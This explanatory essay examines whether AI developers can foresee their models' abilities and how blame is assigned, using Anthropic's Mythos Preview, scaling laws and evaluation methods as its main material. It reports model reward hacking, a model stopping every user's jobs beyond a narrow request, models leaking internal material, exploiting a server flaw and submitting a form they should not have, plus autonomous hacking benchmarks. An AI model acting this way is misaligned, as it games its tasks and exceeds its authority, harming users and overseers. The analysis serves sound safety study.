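# Whether AI developers can foresee what their systems will do, and how intent and blame are assigned when they do not

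## What a developer can know about a model, and when

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write, reason, program and, increasingly, operate computers. The companies that build them choose the data, model size and training method, but not each ability the finished model will have. They discover many of those abilities only by testing, sometimes late. When such an ability does harm, or could, people ask whether the company knew, should have known, or could not have known.

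In February 2026 Anthropic began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, internally. Its testers found that the model could discover zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploit them without human help. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic decided against a general release, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) described a rollout to a handpicked group of technology and security companies instead.

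A developer might have been able to foresee that the model would attack software even though nobody trained it to, because someone who reads code well enough to repair it can often see how to break it. What the developer could have foreseen, what it did foresee, and what it said about the matter are therefore separate questions.

### How a model gets its abilities

A model starts as a mathematical function whose parameters are random numbers. In pretraining, it predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely next time. Programmers write that algorithm but do not enter facts or skills. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that a model learns that apples grow on trees without anyone telling it. Developers measure success by loss, which is lower when the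 model is better at predicting text it has not seen.

The developer then trains the model further. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted to favor whatever scored well. At the end, the developer has billions or trillions of numbers that look random. Nobody can yet work out a model's abilities by studying those numbers, the way an engineer can explain a car by studying its parts. CSET therefore calls the specifics of what a new model can do "discovered, not designed".

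### Five moments of knowledge

A developer can learn of a model's ability before training, during training, after training but before its own staff use it, before release, and after release. The evidence differs a good deal between these stages.

Before training, the developer has a plan and the record of earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes what members look at: how much computation the run will use, whether the design or algorithms have improved, and whether the model will be a flagship. If a team expects a large jump in capability, it may work out who could misuse such a model and how. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to computation and data, help here, but they predict loss better than they predict any particular skill.

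Loss also does not reflect the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. A third OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, so ranking the three by loss alone would have wrongly put it first.

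During training, developers save snapshots of the model and test them for what the Frontier Model Forum calls leading indicators, such as a sudden improvement in predicting specialist scientific text, or benchmark scores well off the pattern of earlier generations. The Forum acknowledges that extrapolating from early snapshots to the final model is hard. Anthropic, for example, saw early signs of very strong general capabilities while training Mythos Preview, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies it. Monitoring also found some reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well on tasks by means the designers did not intend. Anthropic could not tell how this would carry over to real work. It therefore had good reason to expect a strong model but much less idea of what that model would do.

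A model can do damage before any customer uses it, because staff give it access to company systems, but this risk is easy to overlook. Anthropic previously let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review, with roughly a dozen kinds of checks run in parallel. Specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the parameters, which anyone who obtained them could copy and run), and testers replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's coding tools. They found no evidence of coherent hidden goals, and internal use began on February 24.

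The review missed the worst of the behaviour. Anthropic gives several reasons: its automated tester imitated very long working sessions poorly, rare behaviour takes many sessions to show up, a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of ordinary use, and a one-day limit focused the review on blatant failures. The company wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first let staff use these versions. That admission goes against its own interest, so it deserves more weight than a general assurance of care would.

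The evidence improved sharply in the six weeks between the start of internal use and the announcement on April 7. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite a specific warning to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page. The hacking results came from testing in the same period. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company worried most that the model could turn flaws into working components of an attack and then combine them into a complete attack. Even so, Anthropic reported finding oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

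After release, a model has many more users, and new techniques can improve its abilities. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematics with no further training. Good tests also take time. Researchers needed almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 to develop and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. Developers also revise their judgements. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) as very low. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated it as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

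Until a model is released, its developer holds nearly all of this evidence, and outsiders see some of it only occasionally. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview Anthropic's researchers, then redacted much of what METR could publish. Anyone trying to establish what a developer knew in a given month mostly has to start from the developer's own account.

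### Capability, propensity and effect

"What the model can do" conflates three things that a developer may know to very different degrees. A capability is what a model can do under some conditions, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is what it tends to do when several actions are available. An effect is what happens in the world as a result.

When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. The testers had explicitly directed it to attack and given it network access, so the test measured a capability and is no evidence that the model would attack anyone unprompted.

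A model can be better aligned than earlier models and still pose more risk. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains this with Anthropic's comparison to a mountain guide, whose skill takes clients to more dangerous places. The model did better than its predecessors on tests that isolate the propensity to misbehave, but its rare lapses mattered more because it was more capable and people gave it more to do.

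A low rate can still mean many cases when a system makes many decisions. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its internal agents. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions, though a block does not prove that the action would have done harm.

The effects of a model's actions depend on things outside the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal. Claude still had a propensity to act this way, and how much harm it did depended partly on which server and which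 form were involved. A developer can therefore measure a model's capabilities well and estimate its propensities roughly, but still be guessing about its effects.

### States of mind

Blame depends on what someone had in mind as well as on what happened. The four mental states used here are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. They come from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes.

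Suppose a small company trains a model to write captions for holiday photographs. The finished model can also identify the street shown in almost any picture, and a man uses it to find a former partner who moved away to escape him. The harm is the same in every version below.

- Purpose: the company's director wants people in hiding to be found, and sells the model to help men like this one find them.
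- Knowledge: the director does not want this, but customers' messages make it practically certain that some of them will use the model this way. The director sells it anyway, for the revenue.
- Recklessness: an engineer warns that the model has placed several private snapshots correctly and that stalkers could exploit this. The director sees that the risk is substantial, has no good reason for running it, and releases the model without further checks.
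- Negligence: the possibility never occurs to the director. It would have occurred to a reasonable company, since the training data included millions of photographs with their locations attached.

The fifth case is blameless ignorance. The possibility again never occurs to the director, but the training data contains no locations and the company runs every test a careful firm would run. The ability appears a year later, when a user combines the model with a mapping tool that did not exist at release.

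Neither the negligent director nor the blameless one thought about stalkers. They differ in what evidence was available to them beforehand and whether they looked for it. A director's state of mind can also change over time. If the negligent director receives the engineer's warning in March and sales continue in April without a check, the April sales are reckless. In a large company, the engineer may know what the director does not, which leaves open whose knowledge counts as the company's.

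### Four readings of "we did not expect this"

When a developer says that an ability came as a surprise, listeners can take the statement in four ways.

| Reading | Did the developer foresee it? | Could reasonable care have revealed it? | Is the statement honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Yes | Yes | No; it hides earlier knowledge |
| Exaggeration for gain | Perhaps, or there was little to foresee | Perhaps | No; it inflates the surprise or the danger |
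| Oversight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unavoidable surprise | No | No | Yes |

Each explanation requires different evidence. If the developer concealed what it knew, there should be traces, such as a dated test result or an internal warning. If it overlooked the problem, the evidence is a standard check that it skipped or a signal that nobody followed up. An unavoidable surprise would be one that other competent teams with the same information also missed.

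Critics of Anthropic tend to argue that it exaggerates how dangerous its models are, because a frightening model attracts customers, investors and sympathetic regulators. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* traces such warnings back to 2019 and objects that outsiders cannot check them. It is responding to a delay in a training run, for which Anthropic's documents are the only source. The objection is strong where Anthropic holds all the evidence, but weaker for the Mythos hacking results. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi accepts those results because Anthropic had publicly identified numerous bugs, had won the cooperation of the largest technology and security firms, and would soon have been found out if the claims were false. AISI also found an improvement over earlier models in its own tests. This evidence counts against exaggeration, but it does not show when Anthropic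 first expected the ability, so Anthropic may still have concealed the ability or failed to foresee it.

A developer can honestly raise an alarm that turns out to be false. OpenAI at first held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because, as thezvi puts it, the company did not know what it had. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but the caution was reasonable at the time.

### Level of description

Whether anyone could have foreseen an event depends on how broadly one describes it. A man leaves a ladder against his house overnight. A teenager climbs it on a dare, slips, and falls through the roof of the neighbour's greenhouse. It is easy to foresee that someone might climb the ladder and get hurt, but not that a teenager will fall through the greenhouse roof. Both descriptions fit the accident, and people who blame the man will use the broad one while his defenders use the narrow one.

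In the Mythos case, too, the general prediction was easier to make than the specific one. AISI had tracked hacking ability since 2023 and watched models go from barely managing beginners' tasks to much harder ones, so it was safe to predict that the next model would be better at breaking into computers. It was much harder to predict that an early 2026 model would find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems by itself, and Anthropic reported that the model's general gains were above its previous trend. A developer can foresee almost anything if the prediction is broad enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". This is true and would cover nearly any later surprise, but it doesn't indicate which ability to test for or which safeguard to build, so it counts for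 little as foresight of any particular surprise.

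## Predicting abilities from the scale of training

Most forecasts of a finished model's abilities have two steps, predicting loss from the amount of training computation and then predicting a test score from the loss. The second prediction is much less reliable than the first, and a developer can make it only for a test that already exists.

### From computation to loss

At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). If it assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its loss at that point is −ln(p). Its loss on the whole text is the average of these losses. A model that typically gives the right token a 40% chance has a loss of about 0.92.

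In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who both went on to co-found Anthropic, trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data and computation. Researchers now often write the relation with computation like this:

L(C) = E + aC^(-b)

C is the computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), and L(C) is the resulting loss. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation. Some loss would remain because a writer can often choose among several sensible words, and no model can always predict which one. The term aC^(-b) is the part of the loss that more computation can remove. The constant a sets how large that part is, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

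The exponent is small, at about 0.05 by the 2020 team's estimate. At that value, ten times the computation removes only about 11% of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes about a million times the computation. But the curve is very regular. After subtracting E, it becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a developer can train a few small models, draw a line through their results and extend it to larger ones.

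The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. OpenAI made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training began and reported that it was very close to the actual loss. GPT-4 is long out of date, but few developers since have published a forecast that outsiders could compare with the result.

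A forecast like this can still be wrong, partly because the team has to estimate b from small runs. If it estimates 0.055 when the true value is 0.050, and extends the line over a factor of 10,000, it will expect the removable loss to shrink to 60% of what it was, when it will only shrink to 63%. That error is mild. Changing the model design, data or training method is a bigger problem, because a and b describe one combination of the three, and a developer that improves any of them moves to a different curve.

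The floor, E, is uncertain too. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that because nobody knows the floor, progress will appear to slow as models get near it, even if small reductions in loss there mean large gains in intelligence. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, and Pachocki conceded that this is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-3.

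### From loss to a test score

To forecast a score, the developer needs another curve, and it usually has the shape of an S. Weak models all score about the same, then scores climb steeply, then they level off near the top. One common formula is:

score = y₀ + h / (1 + e^(-(α + βz)))

Here z is the model's strength. It can be the loss with its sign reversed, or the logarithm of the computation, in which case the developer skips the loss step. The floor y₀ is the score of a model with no ability at the task (25% on a four-option quiz, by guessing), and h is the distance from the floor to the ceiling. The number α sets the value of z around which the score climbs, and β sets how steeply it climbs.

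Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. Suppose scores on a test rise from 10% to 90% as loss falls from 0.82 to 0.78. A developer that predicts a loss of 0.80 will predict a score of 50%. If the loss turns out to be 0.79, about 1% lower than predicted, the score will be 75%, which is 25 points higher than predicted.

If every earlier model is on the flat part of the curve, with a score near zero, many different S-curves fit the data equally well, so the developer can't tell whether scores will start to rise with the next model or three models later.

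A score also depends on things that loss doesn't measure. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is one reason multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast. A model has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong answers listed, and the probabilities of those wrong answers can rise too. Reinforcement learning adds more error to forecasts, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. IT之家 reported the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

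OpenAI tried the score step for GPT-4 too. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve short Python programming problems, and it was roughly right for most difficulty levels. But it kept only the problems that every smaller model could solve at least once in many attempts, because it is impossible to fit a useful curve to scores that are all zero. The forecast therefore excluded any ability that the small models lacked entirely. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also described a task that involves judging whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

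Zhang, Jin and colleagues made a much larger attempt in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six tests and, for each test, fitted an S-curve that predicts the score directly from pretraining computation. The curves track the 98th percentile, the score that only the best 2% of models with the same pretraining computation exceed, because a developer wants to know how well a given base model could score after good later training. At 10^24 operations, the curves predict about 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

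They then checked whether the curve held over time by fitting it to models from one period and measuring what share of models from the next few months rose above it. On four of the six tests, that share was within two percentage points of the expected value. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve. Results on instruction-following also drifted, but less.

These results are useful but limited. Zhang and colleagues checked later models only within the range of computation that the earlier ones had covered, to avoid extrapolating. This tests whether a curve still holds under newer training methods, but it provides little evidence about models larger than any in the data, which developers at the frontier are usually about to build. Knowing the computation also improved predictions only modestly. The S-curve missed its target share of models by 2.2 percentage points on average,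 compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation.

They also compared raw pretrained models with fully trained ones. The raw models were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. Later training therefore adds most in reasoning, where pretraining gives forecasters the least information.

### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

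Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then accuracy jumped. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

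Some writers use "emergent" for any ability that the developer didn't deliberately train. This is easy to confuse with an ability that appears suddenly, but a model can improve gradually at something nobody trained it to do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from how the tests were scored. If a sum earns a point only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right still scores zero. When the researchers gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a steady improvement. In a public collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model's top choice among several options was correct. They also produced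 "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

Suppose a task has 30 steps, all of which must be right, and errors at different steps are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^30.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, out of 30, on average | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
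| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

A developer that scores each step of a task sees steady improvement from model to model, but if it counts only finished tasks, it sees no successes, then very few, and then a model that succeeds three times out of four. If it gives the weakest model 50 tasks, there is a 94% chance that the model will fail all of them, and the testers may well conclude that it lacks the ability.

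So Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right that a sudden jump in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model. But many things people care about are all or nothing. An intruder who gets 29 of the 30 steps of an attack right is still outside the network. The 74% is what matters to the victim, even if another way of marking would have made the increase look gradual.

Whether a developer could have foreseen the jump depends on what it measured. If it had recorded accuracy per step on two or three earlier models, it could have extended that line, raised the result to the 30th power and predicted the jump. If nobody recorded it, the developer would be honestly surprised, even though accuracy per step had followed a smooth curve. Whether it should have measured the steps depends on how much time and money the measurement would have taken and how much reason there was to worry about the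 task.

Even a careful developer could get this calculation wrong, because it requires knowing the steps in the task, and a model may find a route with fewer. The model may also learn to correct itself. If it starts catching and repairing half of its errors, its accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and its success on the whole task from 4% to 21%, although its first attempts are no better.

Marking can't explain every jump, either, because some abilities arrive abruptly even under a fair measure. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined five public sets of small models called Pythia, whose makers saved copies at many points during training. The ability was induction, which here means recognising that a sequence has appeared earlier in the text and continuing it the same way. Howe measured it by how much better a model predicted repeated text, a continuous measure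 that allows partial credit. The advantage was 0.02 after about one billion tokens of training and 9.7 at the next saved copy, after about two billion. This jump happened within one training run, whereas Wei and Schaeffer compared finished models of different sizes, so it doesn't settle their dispute.

### Forecasting an abrupt ability

If scores sit at zero until an ability arrives, a forecaster needs some other quantity that moves earlier. Researchers have tried a few.

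In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a task, meaning that they trained them further on examples of it. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a smaller size than untuned ones, and the more examples they get, the smaller that size is. The team varied the number of examples and fitted a curve to the results to estimate the point at which a model with no fine-tuning would begin to succeed. They tried this on four standard tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge, and in some cases correctly predicted the ability for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

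A fourfold increase is small compared with early GPT releases, which were roughly a hundred times larger than their predecessors, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The method also needs a set of examples of the task, so it only works for abilities that someone has already thought of.

Howe looked inside the network instead. Induction depends on a simpler component that forms first, an attention head that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 tiny two-layer models on an artificial language. They were identical except for their random starting values, but induction appeared anywhere from step 5,650 to step 7,400. An alarm set to go off when the simpler component reached a set strength did so a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the run. The order of the alarms across runs almost perfectly matched the order in which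 induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new runs. Induction appeared within the rule's 300-step window in ten out of ten runs with a wider model and nine out of ten with a new artificial language. The rule failed when the learning rate changed, because halving the rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. A proportional rule held up better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came at 84% of the time it took for the ability to appear.

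The most instructive test was one Howe designed to make the method fail. It used a new artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful even if induction never followed. Howe trained ten models in which induction could not form, and the method gave a false alarm in all ten. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour as well as the internal one removed the false alarms. But this fix depended on knowing how induction works, which researchers have studied for years and understand about as well as anything in a language model. A developer worried about hacking would first have to find out which internal components develop before it, in a network far larger than two layers.

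Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models could forecast training runs. They collected 682 real runs and showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and some of the code. The forecaster then had to predict the rest of the curve. A skill score of 0 means the forecast was no better than repeating the last value shown, and a score of 1 means it was perfect.

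The best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and the best ordinary curve-fitting method scored 0.62, so reading the code and description made little difference there. The gap was much larger on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, at 0.43 against 0.13. Every method lost most of its skill on 232 runs collected from the public, which had sparse records, and none could reliably identify in advance which runs would fail. Showing the forecaster related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%. A developer with a long, well-kept record of its own training should therefore forecast better than an outsider.

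Many of these runs were small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues' examples include fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model and reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were also of loss and reward, which developers track during training. Even a perfect forecast of a reward curve would show only how well the model will do on its training tasks, not what else it will be able to do.

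### Why the trends broke

All these methods assume that the next model will continue the pattern of earlier ones. In 2026 several patterns changed at once.

In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the figure then changed very little for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss of GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was barely better than GPT-4's, and that the big improvements came afterwards.

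*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a paper from the evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76. A forecaster extending the old line from 0.90 would have expected to reach that level in a little over six years, but on the new line it takes about eleven months.

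This is consistent with the scaling law, which relates loss to computation, whereas METR's lines relate loss to the calendar. If a company keeps its training runs the same size for two years and then makes them much larger, loss will stay flat and then drop, even though the formula holds throughout. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that something like this should be the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused computing power available. gw doesn't claim to be sure of this, but criticises METR for leaving it out.

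This account has decent support. Transformer reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate, because chips were scarce and companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the older trend, so at least some outsiders foresaw that pretraining would pick up again, though not how steeply. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. If so, the people who planned those investments were much better placed to expect a sharp fall than anyone extending the public trend.

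Part of the bend might come from the measurement. thezvi mentions a worry that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI admits its test text is small. thezvi doubts that this explains the result. The change in tokens also happened well before the bend, so it is a weak explanation for a sudden drop in 2026.

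Outsiders could also go wrong because they didn't know how much computation companies were using. In December 2026 Kaplan, replying to OpenAI, wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in ability. McCandlish made the same point. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and some used far less. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir_Nesov notes that the company's largest models could well have used more.

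One way to put better algorithms into the scaling law is to multiply the computation by an efficiency factor g:

L = E + a(gC)^(-b)

If new methods make each operation as effective as ten were before, g is 10, and the loss falls as far as it would have with the old methods and ten times the computing power. A developer can estimate g by testing its new methods on small models. An outsider usually knows neither g nor C. An outsider who overestimates C will think the newest models gained little from a lot of computation, and will base any forecast for the next model on that mistake.

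g can also start growing faster. METR investigated how much Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up its research. As thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relates, it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had made a forecast for the year, expected 1.15 to 1.3 times. These were well-informed people who follow the question closely, and they were too low. In the same period Anthropic's Mythos Preview came in above the company's own previous trend.

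An earlier acceleration shows why no single measure would have been enough. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly that time, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration, and relying only on the published scores of released models could have made a forecaster slow to notice the one in 2026.

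### Abilities that nobody has a test for

If a developer has a stable training recipe and good records, it can forecast its next model's loss closely and its average score on an existing test roughly. Score forecasts work best for tests on which earlier models score neither near the bottom nor near the top of the scale. On many older tests, current models are already at the top. A developer can use these forecasts to plan and to judge how worried to be in general, but not to predict what the model will be able to do that no earlier model could.

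OpenAI's record is good evidence that abilities are hard to predict from the scale of training. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki links levels of loss to abilities: fluent conversation at 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. But he made the list afterwards, and he stressed that it had not been obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted it. That may be an overstatement, since plenty of people expected better models to be better at mathematics, but the list contains no dated forecast that anyone can check.

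Pachocki similarly expects further transformative abilities as loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". If one of these abilities causes harm, critics will want to know how hard OpenAI had looked for that ability.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, mostly without important results. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another in an internal chat. OpenAI had not foreseen this from the loss figure, but it found out quickly because it was already testing its models on these problems.

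## What tests of a finished model can and cannot show

After training, a developer can find out what its model can do by giving it tasks, instead of having to forecast its abilities. OpenAI discovered its model's mathematical ability this way. But while a test can show that a model has an ability, it can hardly ever show that the model lacks one.

### From a threat to a judgement

In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described how leading developers test for dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer worries that a criminal with little technical skill could use its model to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. The developer works with security experts to write a threat scenario, an account of how such an attack would go. It then chooses tasks that stand in for the hard parts of the attack, tries to get the model's best performance on them, scores the results and decides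 whether the risk is acceptable. The developer can miss a dangerous ability at any of these steps.

Experts base threat scenarios mostly on past attacks and on what they expect models to be able to do. Developers have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and models that do research or act without supervision. If a model turns out to be good at some other kind of harm, developers will have no scenario for it and so won't have tested for it.

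The cheapest test is a standard benchmark. If the new model scores no higher than an older one that the developer has already judged safe, the developer may stop testing there, usually within days. But a model can match the older one on general science questions and still have improved at one dangerous skill. A more specific test covers a bottleneck, a step the criminal needs and can't do alone. In the hospital case, the experts might choose writing the attack code. If the model writes poor code but is very good at talking staff into giving up their passwords, it will score poorly and still be useful to the criminal. The most realistic option is to simulate most of the attack, with some novices using the model and others using only ordinary resources. This is so expensive that, according to the Forum, it may not be feasible for every model.

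The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Without it, a model may refuse the task, misread the instructions or lack a tool it needs. Testers therefore often use a version that rarely refuses, and give it tools, better prompts and more time to reason. The Forum advises testers to put in as much effort as a realistic attacker would, which means they have to guess how much effort that is.

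The effort testers put in can determine a test's result. Cheng and colleagues describe ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 already repaired flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Mythos Preview took full control of the component in 21 cases. No other model did so with the standard setup, but one managed it in two cases with a proprietary scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and supplies it with tools and instructions.

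Scoring can hide an ability too. A second benchmark, ExploitGym, asks models to attack programs through one specified flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded that way on 157 of 898 tasks within two hours. Including successes through a different flaw raises its total to 226, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 from 15 to 36. The stricter count makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but an attack can harm a hospital whichever flaw the intruder uses. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic found results can also change with the order of the answer options, or with whether a question is multiple-choice.

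Someone has to decide how much risk a test score implies. One common approach is to compare novices using the model with human experts, and to treat the risk as acceptable while the novices remain well below expert level. This assumes that people somewhat below expert level can't do serious harm.

Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 left a lot of room for judgement. Graders estimated that the work teams did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the next biology threshold. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that it was unclear how much higher the number would have to be to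 change it. The complaint is fair, because a developer that doesn't fix a number in advance can judge every new model to be only a little more dangerous than the last and never conclude that one has reached the threshold.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, so one genuine success shows that the model has it. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed under the conditions tested, and it might have succeeded with another prompt, another tool or a longer run. The best performance testers obtained is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. If their best attempt solves 40 tasks out of 100, the model can solve at least 40 and possibly more.

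AISI, the British testing institute, recently built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of that model's successes as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it can't do the task, because, as AISI pointed out, better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all improve results.

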